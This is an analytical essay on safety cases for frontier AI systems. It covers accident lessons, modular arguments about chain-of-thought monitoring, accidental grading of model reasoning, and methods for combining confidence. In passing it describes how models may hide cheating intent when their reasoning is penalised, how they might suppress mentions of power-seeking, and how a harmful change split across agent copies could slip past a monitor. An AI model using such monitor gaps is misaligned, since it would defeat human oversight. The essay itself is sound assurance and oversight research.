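The 30-year flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it came from a fleet with different equipment and lighter use. For the first twenty years or so, the aircraft lacked the permanent refuelling equipment that probably supplied the fuel for the fire. From the late 1990s, the RAF flew the Nimrods much harder while the airframes aged and maintenance problems grew. The engineers also had records of repeated fuel leaks, which provided one of the two things needed for a fire.

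For the 737 MAX, there is less evidence that the conclusion was settled in advance. House investigators wrote that pressure to meet the schedule was visible to everyone at Boeing who worked on the programme. Such pressure makes an inconvenient result harder to accept, but it is not evidence that Boeing had decided beforehand what its tests would show.

Each failure has a plausible equivalent in the coding-agent case.

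| Failure | What it might look like for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| A reviewer relies on a signature instead of the work | The head of security signs the monitoring premise because the monitoring team's manager has signed it, and the manager has read only the summary |
| A change in one part does not reach the others | In the second week, engineers let the agent update customers' software, but the hazard list still assumes that it cannot |
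| A premise belongs to nobody | The monitoring team expects the engineer on duty to stop the agent after an alert, and no one has told the engineers about the alerts |
| The reviewer depends on the party under review | An outside reviewer sees only the transcripts that the testers chose for her |
| The conclusion comes before the analysis | The company has announced a launch date, and the previous agent caused no trouble |

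Asking reviewers what they read would identify those who signed a report without reading it, but not assumptions that nobody was responsible for checking. A reviewer can read every page and still miss a hazard that no team was assigned to examine.

### Leveson's objection and Haddon-Cave's reply

Nancy Leveson blames such failures partly on the safety case itself. She made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and defended it in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. She worries mainly about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. Leveson thinks reviewers have the same bias, because they start from the safety case's argument and tend to follow its reasoning.

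The Nimrod fits this description well. Once the writers of its safety case had claimed that the bay had a system for putting out fires, a reader had less reason to think hard about fire there. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases and reject some common complaints about them, such as the idea that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but they regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible.

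Leveson argued that regulators would do better with specific rules based on past accidents, because she thinks judging a new argument each time demands an impractical amount of expertise. In 2014 the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked in reply why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf do not suffer from it "in spades".

Ladkin meant this as a point against Leveson, but the 737 MAX seems to weaken both their arguments. The American system of rules and delegated checks failed badly, so Ladkin could not now cite its checkers as proof that the bias is harmless. Leveson preferred this kind of system to safety cases, but it did not stop a manufacturer from giving an incomplete account of a new function. Rules based on past accidents also require a history of accidents with similar systems, and frontier models have only a short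 one.

Leveson also made the stronger claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In *Review of Leveson Paper*, the consultant Peter Wilkinson questioned this "bold statement". A simple comparison of accident rates could not settle the question, because governments tend to require safety cases from industries that are already dangerous.

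Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep safety cases, although he thought that military ones had created a culture of "paper safety" and had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence. In his 2017 speech he called them invaluable when people use them properly.

He proposed that the ministry write the documents itself instead of outsourcing them to industry, and that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft have a major part in the work. He wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", so that authors would focus on managing danger and stop assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, engineers at the University of York, had similarly advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". The new name did not catch on, as the title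 of the Military Aviation Authority's manual shows.

These reforms deal with ignorance better than with bias. A mechanic from Kinloss could have told the authors that the duct stayed hot throughout flight and that the couplings leaked. But the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was also common inside the Ministry of Defence, so bringing the work in-house would have left it largely to people who shared that belief. Kelly noted that organisations often overlook the need for someone with the skill to attack a safety case's assumptions. One summary of the mailing-list discussion concluded that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. Nuclear operators, for example, use independent challenge for this purpose. Confirmation bias is therefore a good reason to distrust a safety case that nobody has tried to break, but a weaker reason to stop writing the argument down, because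 a critic can attack an assumption more easily once it is on paper.

### What two accidents cannot show

The Nimrod and 737 MAX accidents show how divided checking can fail, but not how often it does. Accident investigators do not study aircraft whose checking was divided among several organisations and which then flew safely for decades. The two cases also do not show that one person or one organisation would have done better.

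The two cases also do not show how dangerous each failure is. The Nimrod had all five, so we cannot tell what would have happened if only one had been absent. If QinetiQ had read the reports, it might have insisted that somebody investigate H73, or it might have shared the general belief that the aircraft was safe and signed anyway. Haddon-Cave's judgement that a careful safety case would have saved XV230 is reasonable, but he knew which hazard had killed the crew, whereas in 2004 that hazard was one entry in a long list.

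Apparent successes are hard to interpret for the same reason. Until the fire in September 2006, anyone who looked only at outcomes could have counted the Nimrod safety case as a success, even though the document had the same flaws then.

Evidence from before an accident is more useful here. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the air-conditioning unit's hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". Audits can also reveal weak safety cases for aircraft that have never crashed. The Military Aviation Authority found that military safety cases were too often just stores of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe.

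## Dividing the argument and tracing the evidence

Safety engineers often draw an argument as a diagram, so that a specialist can find the part she is competent to check and see how the rest of the argument depends on it. One common scheme is *claims-arguments-evidence*, or CAE. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the monitor flags dangerous commands within four minutes". Evidence is a test result, a log or an analysis, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Authors sometimes leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI framework that put evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, so readers had to work out for themselves why the evidence was enough.

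*Goal structuring notation*, or GSN, is more detailed. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases that used it. A GSN diagram runs from a top-level goal, through strategies that explain how the goal breaks down, to references to data or results. Boxes at the side hold the context and assumptions. For a large system, engineers divide the diagram into *modules*, each with its own author. Other authors see only the goals a module supports and the assumptions behind it. When one module relies on a goal from another, a *contract* records the goal and the conditions under which it holds.

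*Assurance 2.0*, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, builds on CAE with stricter rules. Wherever several lower claims support a higher one, the author must write a side warrant. The coding agent's case has one at the top, but each of the five premises rests on further claims, and those steps need side warrants too. Authors and reviewers then look for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used this method and listed missing side warrants among the case's faults.

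Assurance 2.0 also lets authors reuse arguments through *theories*. A theory is a self-contained account of one way to gain assurance, such as testing a monitor with planted attacks, and the conditions under which it works. With a library of theories, an author could assemble much of a safety case from parts that experts had already criticised, and a reviewer would mainly check that each theory's conditions held. Few arguments about frontier models are settled enough for such a library yet.

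### Splitting the monitoring premise

One premise of the coding-agent case is that monitoring catches dangerous actions in time. Suppose this means an engineer on duty recognises the danger within ten minutes. The monitor is another AI model, which reads the agent's commands and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning the agent writes out before acting. Checking the whole premise would take knowledge of logging, model training, detection and staff rotas, so the developer splits it into four modules.

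| Module | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The agent can act only through tools on the approved list | Every action, with the reasoning behind it, reaches the monitor within one minute |
| Readable reasoning | No grader scored the agent's reasoning during training | If the agent plans something dangerous, the plan appears in its reasoning |
| Detection | The logs are complete and the reasoning is readable | The monitor flags at least 95% of dangerous actions within four minutes |
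| Alert handling | There are at most 20 alerts a day | The engineer on duty reads each alert within five minutes and recognises a real one |

The side warrant is that every dangerous action produces a log, the monitor flags nearly all of them, and the engineer recognises the alert. These steps take one, four and five minutes, which together meet the ten-minute limit in the premise. But the monitor may miss 5% of dangerous actions, and those need a separate argument, such as that they are too minor to cause severe harm. None of the four specialists would have needed to notice this gap, because each guarantee is fine by itself.

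Every assumption also needs a module or team to support it. Detection depends on complete logs, which the logging module guarantees. That guarantee depends on the approved list covering every tool the agent can reach, so a contract has to name a team that will vouch for the list. The assumption about training is harder to assign, because the monitoring team may never have spoken to the training staff who know whether a grader scored the agent's reasoning.

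Apollo Research, an outside assessor, has divided a real argument in a similar way. According to thezvi, a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, or "subversion". It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Different specialists can examine the training data and the usage logs, but the claims depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of observed attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence.

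### When sound modules fail together

Two modules can each be correct and still fail together because the teams that wrote them had different systems in mind. Suppose the detection team measured its 95% on version 7 of the agent, and release engineering then ships version 8, which the company has trained to keep its reasoning short. The detection team's result is still true of version 7, and release engineering has correctly recorded what it shipped, but nobody has shown that the monitor works on version 8. This danger is realistic, since *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, lists penalties for long reasoning among the reasons reasoning may become less useful to monitors.

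Teams can also have different users in mind. The alert-handling team tested its rota with 200 engineers, whose agents set off about 20 alerts a day. If the approval covers 2,000 engineers who work in the same way, their agents will set off about 200 alerts a day, or one every seven minutes, and the engineer on duty will probably start to dismiss alerts unread.

Differences in settings cause the same problem. The detection team ran one copy of the agent at a time, while the engineers run thirty copies on a single project. If a harmful change is divided among thirty copies, each transcript the monitor reads may look harmless.

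A contract can expose such mismatches if both teams have to enter the model version, the users and the settings. Someone who knows nothing about monitors could then compare the entries. Having every module refer to one shared description of the system also helps, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers give reviewers such a description. But these measures only catch differences in details that somebody thought to write down. If the teams assume different numbers of copies and the contract has no line for that number, their entries will match and the case will still be wrong.

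### What a record of evidence should contain

The detection team's 95% comes from trials with planted attacks. A good record of those trials would give the versions of the agent and the monitor, the tools the agent had, and any limits on its time or reasoning. It would name the people who ran the trials and list the runs they left out and the approaches they tried and dropped. It would also state the claim that the result supports, so that anyone who later finds a fault in the trials can tell which parts of the safety case have lost their support.

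Whether a claim holds can depend on which runs the team excludes. Suppose the team planted 400 attacks, 12 runs crashed, and the monitor caught 370 of the remaining 388. That is 95.4%, which meets the target. If the attacks caused the crashes by disabling the monitor, the team should count those runs as misses, and the result falls to 92.5%.

Dropped attempts matter because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a team builds twenty monitors, each with a true catch rate of 90%, and tests each one on 100 attacks. The scores will vary by chance, and the best monitor will typically catch about 95. If the team reports only that result, the approver sees 95% for a monitor that will catch 90% in use. The test was honest, but the approver needs to know about the other nineteen monitors to interpret the score.

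METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. A tester could count a task the model solved by cheating as a success, count it as a failure, or leave it out, and an approver who sees only the final number cannot tell which. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. A record of who ran a test should also include who could veto publication, because that person can affect what readers learn.

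Outside testers need some facts that only the developer has. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The answers are evidence too, so the safety case should record who gave them and what that person had checked. The underlying transcripts also need protection, and The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage.

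### How much a spot check can find

A large safety case may rest on thousands of records, and reviewers may have time to check only a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is defective, each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a sound one. The chance that *n* checks all land on sound records is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one defect is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 2% of the records are defective, 100 random checks will find at least one defective record about 87% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 149 checks. If 100 random checks find no defects, the reviewer can be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of the records are defective. In a set of 10,000, that could still mean 300 defective records.

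The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises a defect when she sees one. If she recognises only one in ten, her chance of finding any defects falls from 87% to 18%. If a tester has deleted a failed run and tidied up the record, the reviewer may never find the problem, however many records she reads. She would have to compare the records with something the tester did not write, such as the computing cluster's list of jobs.

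Random checks are also poor at finding rare but decisive defects. If one record in 10,000 is bad, 100 checks have a 1% chance of finding it, yet the whole case may depend on that record. Reviewers should therefore check all the records behind any claim whose failure would invalidate the case, and sample the rest.

### When OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

Arguments about monitoring often assume that no grader scored the model's reasoning during training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains why. Researchers found that models often stated in their reasoning that they planned to cheat on a task. When the researchers penalised these "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

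On 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another AI model, reads what the model did and gives it a score that affects the reward. In some runs, the graders could also read the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI discovered the mistake after building a system to detect such grading automatically and scanning its past training runs. These details appear in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw OpenAI's post in draft.

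OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on how well monitors could read these models. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, and access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the grader's scores. OpenAI's monitorability score, which comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, various amounts of training did not change properties of the reasoning such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments involved more graded samples than any of the released models.

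Redwood Research mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would have had about releasing the affected models. It was still concerned about effects too small for these methods to detect. For example, if the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and the grader penalised it only in those attempts, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

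The spot-check formula shows how hard this would be to find. The suspicious attempts would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A reviewer who read 10,000 random transcripts would have a 14% chance of seeing one, and she would need to read about 200,000 for a 95% chance. If she knew which attempts the grader had scored, she would need to read only about 3,000 of those for the same chance. She would also have to look early in training, because once a model has learned to keep quiet, the later transcripts contain nothing to find.

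Redwood Research put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such things at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the 0.1% scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also kept the scale of the training secret for commercial reasons. This matters because a tiny fraction of an enormous training run can still be a lot of training. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but Redwood still thought the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed that OpenAI was reporting selectively.

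In the coding-agent case, a discovery like this would show that the assumption behind the readable-reasoning module was false, but the module's guarantee might still be true. The developer would need a new argument that the grading was too weak to matter. That argument would be much harder to check than the original assumption, which was a simple claim about how the company had set up its training.

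In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used an AI review of the model's reasoning to help judge that the model was probably not deliberately underperforming on tests. If the coding agent's testers did the same, one mistake in training could weaken both the premise about the agent's abilities and the premise about monitoring.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* noted that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so the mistake did less harm to its argument. The same post, written before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but the lack of a reported mistake turned out to be poor evidence that OpenAI hadn't made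 one.

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express. That rule would restore the module's assumption for future models, but the assumption may not be enough to support the guarantee. Redwood Research pointed out that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit the earlier model's habits, and that grading only a model's answers can also change its reasoning. The side warrant would have to address both problems.

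It would also need regular updating. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that OpenAI saw models' lack of control over their reasoning as a good sign. Telling models they were being monitored raised their control by at most four percentage points. By November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Pachocki, 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control, while calling monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

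### The criticism from safety engineering

OpenAI's mistake happened during training, which Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for frontier AI have neglected. In traditional safety engineering, authors start the case when development starts and update it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers mostly argue a finished model is safe because nobody has found a serious problem with it.

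They direct much of this criticism at *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an influential early framework. The paper introduces its subject as decisions about whether to train and deploy AI systems, but its framework concentrates on deployment. The accidental grading supports the criticism, because OpenAI found the problem by examining its training runs, and a test of the finished model might have missed it.

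Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers define hazards. Many safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But safety engineers already treat a badly specified goal as a hazard, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether it should count only once it threatens that much harm. Engineers normally log smaller hazards and assign someone to reduce them. The accidental grading caused no known harm, so a developer that tracked only routes to catastrophe might have had nowhere to record it.

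Their more sweeping argument is weaker. They write that Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues justify safety cases by their use in other industries, and that this justification fails if AI researchers don't adopt those industries' methods. But every paper they surveyed draws on those methods or their literature in some form. Buhl and colleagues also give reasons that don't depend on precedent, including that a written argument helps developers and outsiders find weaknesses in a risk assessment. Some of the faults are also to be expected in early work. Anthropic called its own published examples "sketches of the argument structure" and said a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

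The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Aircraft engineers can often calculate how a part will behave from its design, but AI developers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from how they trained it, so they must rely more on tests of the finished model, however carefully they document its development. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer to frontier AI. They offer a GSN argument that covers deceptive models and dangerous weapons knowledge and includes controls before, during and after deployment. It shows how to arrange such an argument, but its evidence comes from published research rather than records about a particular model, so it does not test whether the method would have caught a mistake like OpenAI's.

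Practice has since moved towards their position. OpenAI's September guidelines deal with training itself, and the company now requires a safety review between stages. Feakins and colleagues might still object. They criticise proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of development affect one another. They are right about the danger, but a developer can divide the work by stage if contracts connect the stages. Such a contract would require the training team to tell the people writing the deployment case which graders had read the model's reasoning, even if the training team had already judged the effect negligible.

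## Combining many judgements into one verdict

Suppose the coding agent's five teams have finished their work, their contracts match, and the reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five premises. The approver has to turn these judgements into a single yes or no. The right level of confidence in the whole safety case could be as low as 75%.

### Five premises at 95%

If the premises are independent, learning that one is false tells the approver nothing about the others. The chance that all five are true is then

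0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95^5 ≈ 77%

Premises about the same agent are rarely independent. For example, an agent that recognises tests could mislead both the capability testers and the people who run trials that use planted attacks. But the approver can still work out limits that hold however the premises depend on each other.

She finds the lower limit by adding up the chances that each premise is false. Each chance is 5%, so the chance that at least one of the five is false is at most 5 × 5% = 25%. It reaches 25% only if no two premises are ever false together. The probability that all five are true is therefore at least 75%. She finds the upper limit by noting that all five cannot be true more often than any one of them, so the probability that all five are true is at most 95%. It reaches 95% only if all five are false in exactly the same circumstances.

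For *n* premises with confidences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the chance that all are true is at most the smallest of the *c*'s and at least *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ − (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative. The side warrant also has to be true. If the reviewers are 95% confident in that as well, the lower limit drops from 75% to 70%.

A shared cause of failure moves the figure up towards 95%, because several premises then tend to fail together rather than separately. The higher figure is less reassuring than it seems, because when such a failure does happen, the agent is more capable than the tests suggested and the monitoring doesn't work either.

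A 23% chance of a false premise is not a 23% chance of severe harm. The premises are supposed to be enough for safety, but the agent may be safe without all of them. Someone may have trained it further after the tests without making it dangerous, or the monitor may miss a kind of attack that the agent never attempts. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a formula for this, taken from guidance on software for nuclear plants:

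*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Here *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is correct, and *R*₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the chance of severe harm over the three months is 1 in 100,000 if the coding agent's argument is correct and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. With *P* at 77%, the overall risk is about 1 in 4,200, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Raising *P* to 95% would cut the risk to about 1 in 17,000. The developer could do better by restricting the agent's permissions so that severe harm is less likely if the argument is wrong. If *R*₂ fell to 1 in 10,000 and *P* stayed at 77%, the overall risk would be about 1 in 33,000.

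The formula also shows that a strict threshold requires very high confidence in the argument. Buhl and colleagues used a threshold of 1 in 10 million per year in their sketch. If a wrong argument carried a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to be 99.99% confident in its argument to meet that threshold, even if a correct argument meant no risk.

### Premises that support a claim in different ways

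Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend two calculations for Assurance 2.0, multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the resulting confidence keeps falling as an argument gets longer, almost regardless of how its parts fit together. They now choose the calculation according to how the lower claims support the higher one. For three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, the results differ widely depending on the calculation.

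| How the three claims support the conclusion | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on one another (lower limit) | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before (with 89% and 95% for the second and third once the earlier ones hold) | 76% |
| Each covers a different situation, all equally weighted | 85% |
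| Each addresses the same doubts, and the strongest covers everything the others cover | 90% |
| Each independently rules out the same problem | 99.7% |

Detection builds on logging, and alert handling builds on detection. An average across situations is right only if exactly one of them will occur, so an engineer with two hazards needs a third category for both occurring together.

The highest combined confidence requires the strongest assumption, that the methods fail independently. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an engineer is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automated analysis. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong only 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the time, which gives 99.5% confidence. If she is only 90% confident that the methods are different enough to fail independently, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5%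 by 90% and get just under 90%. That is lower than the 95% she had from testing alone, even though running a second analysis cannot make the tests worse. The calculation is cautious, but an approver who took it literally might conclude that the company should have skipped the second check.

### When reviewers vote

Committees often avoid such calculations by voting. This creates the discursive dilemma, which arises with as few as three reviewers and two premises.

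| Reviewer | The tests bring out the agent's real abilities | Monitoring catches dangerous actions in time | The case should pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, and all three agree that the case needs both premises. Each premise gets two votes out of three, but only Ana accepts both, so only she thinks the case should pass. The committee therefore approves the agent if it votes on the premises and refuses it if it votes on the conclusion.

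The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can work for any combination of consistent opinions, count every member equally, treat every statement in the same way, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views. A committee therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It could let specialists count for more on their own subject, or vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows from them.

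Whether the committee votes on the premises or on the conclusion affects which errors it makes. Suppose each reviewer judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If both premises are true, the case passes 80% of the time with a vote on premises and 70% with a vote on the conclusion. If one premise is false, the case wrongly passes 9% of the time with a vote on premises and 7% with a vote on the conclusion. For an agent that could cause severe harm, passing an unsound case is a worse mistake than rejecting a sound one, which favours voting on the conclusion.

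Voting on premises helps accountability because the committee records what it accepted and the approver can ask who argued for each part. But if the agent later causes harm, Ben and Chloe can both truthfully say they thought the case should fail. If the committee votes on the conclusion instead, each reviewer answers for a verdict on the whole case, but the developer receives a refusal without an agreed reason. Because a majority accepts each premise, it isn't clear which one the developer should repair.

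Both methods also treat a doubt as one vote among three. Ben may be the only reviewer who has examined the logs, and he may have found the tool that sends none, which would still be a problem if the others outvoted him. It would be better to record his doubt and Chloe's as two defeaters and have someone investigate them before anybody votes.

### What another reviewer adds

The best-known argument for asking more people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent. Then a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% in a group of eleven. If each member is right less than half the time, a larger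 group does worse.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet in a company. If two reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that both learned the subject from the same manual, which leaves them with a common blind spot. It makes both of them miss the flaw 20% of the time. In the remaining 80% of cases, their errors are independent. Each still misses 30% overall, so each must miss a share *x* of the remaining cases such that

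0.2 + 0.8*x* = 0.3, which gives *x* = 0.125

Both then miss the flaw with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

The reviewers' individual records look the same in both pairs, although the second pair misses the flaw more than twice as often. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot hardly helps. Ten of them would all miss the flaw 20% of the time, whereas ten independent reviewers would all miss it about six times in a million. Condorcet's majority finds the flaw at most 80% of the time, however many reviewers with this blind spot vote.

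Adding a weaker reviewer with different training can help more than adding another strong one. If a third person misses 40% of these flaws, but her errors are unrelated to those of the first two, all three miss 8.5% of them (40% of the 21.25% that the first two both miss).

A company could look for shared blind spots by planting 100 known flaws in practice documents. If two reviewers each miss 30 flaws, and 21 of those are the same, their errors are not independent. The test only covers the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

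These figures for joint misses assume that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop the case, whereas a majority vote requires more than half of the reviewers to object. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 30% of the time, a majority misses it 22% of the time, but all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. Letting one objection stop the case also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a sound premise 10% of the time, at least one of them does so 27% of the time, compared with 3% for a majority. That rate is too high if every objection means refusal, but it may be acceptable if an objection only starts an investigation.

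### Asking experts for a number

Most of the numbers these calculations start from have to come from people's judgement. The *Delphi method* is a common way to collect such judgements. An organiser asks each expert separately for an estimate and the reasons for it, then sends everyone a summary. The experts may revise their estimates, and the organiser repeats the process until the experts largely agree or a set number of rounds is over. Because the experts don't debate in a room, a senior manager has less chance to dominate.

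Agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then each expert has seen what the others think. Suppose four experts give the monitoring premise 95% and a fifth gives it 60% because she knows about the missing logs. The average is 88%. If she adopts the majority's figure in the next round, the average rises to 95%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent. The approver should therefore see the first-round answers and the reasons for any that differ sharply from the rest.

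Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now more than two years old. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. They tested this method on 100 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Although the site's human forecasters had more recent information, the panel was better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

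A forecaster who gives every question the same probability can be perfectly calibrated if that probability matches the share of events that happen, even if they cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. The panel did give less extreme answers than the Metaculus forecasters.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning a published template for a safety case on cyber misuse. The panel gave 67% to the doubt that developers have little incentive to shut a system down, and 19% to the doubt that models scheme to get around further training. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is reproducible, but a panel can make the same mistake in every run, especially when all its members are copies of one model. These estimates also may never be checked against an outcome, unlike answers to forecasting questions, which resolve within months.

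Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in a small part of the same template, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and take the AI offline within one more. Seven parts of this fragment needed a probability, including the side warrants. Multiplying illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90% gave 17% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts gave a lower limit of zero.

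For the claim to reach 95%, each of the seven parts needed about 99.3%. A whole safety case has far more parts. With 100, each would need about 99.95%, and no Delphi panel could tell 99.95% from 99.5%. Barrett and colleagues noted that arguments with several independent lines of support might do better. But Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined this fragment and concluded that multiplying was right for it, because each step depends on the one before.

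The numbers may be more useful for deciding what to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with doubts about the logic of the argument, followed by those that could force a major redesign. They rank the rest by adding the probability that a doubt is correct to the confidence gained by refuting it, and dividing the sum by the effort required. The problem with adding is that, with equal weights and equal effort, a doubt that is 75% likely to be correct but hardly affects the claim ranks above one that is 5% likely to be correct but would halve confidence in the claim. Multiplying them would reverse the order. The team can also change the weights, and Barrett and colleagues advise testing how much they affect the ranking.

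### The evidence against calculated confidence

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, questioned whether such calculations deserve any trust. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), they examined twelve techniques, whose inventors had usually given a worked example with a plausible result. Hardly any of the inventors had tested whether their technique worked for practising engineers, or compared its results with what later happened to real systems.

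Graydon and Holloway repeated the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby, who defend a rival method, describe several of these counterexamples. In one, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list and the list is complete. When confidence in the list fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. With such a technique, the coding agent's developer could report 86% confidence in safety while knowing that its hazard list was almost certainly incomplete.

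Another counterexample involved averaging the confidence in separate claims. If one claim has 95% confidence and another 50%, their average is 72.5%. But if the author divides the first claim into ten smaller ones and gives each 95%, the average rises to 91% without any new evidence. An author under pressure could raise the score just by reorganising the document.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 allows a calculation only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. Reviewers would not accept a hazard list held at 0.01% confidence, so the calculation would never start. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that each of the ten smaller claims would have less evidence behind it, so an assessor should assign each a lower confidence.

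The first reply works for extreme values, but Bloomfield and Rushby give no general figure for how confident a reviewer must be before treating a claim as true, so it is unclear whether a claim held at 60% would qualify. The second reply relies on assessors to notice the change and adjust their numbers correctly. Graydon and Holloway's main complaint still applies, because Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with derivations and invented examples rather than experiments. Practitioners seem to share the doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews about safety cases with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

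### When a number helps and when a list is better

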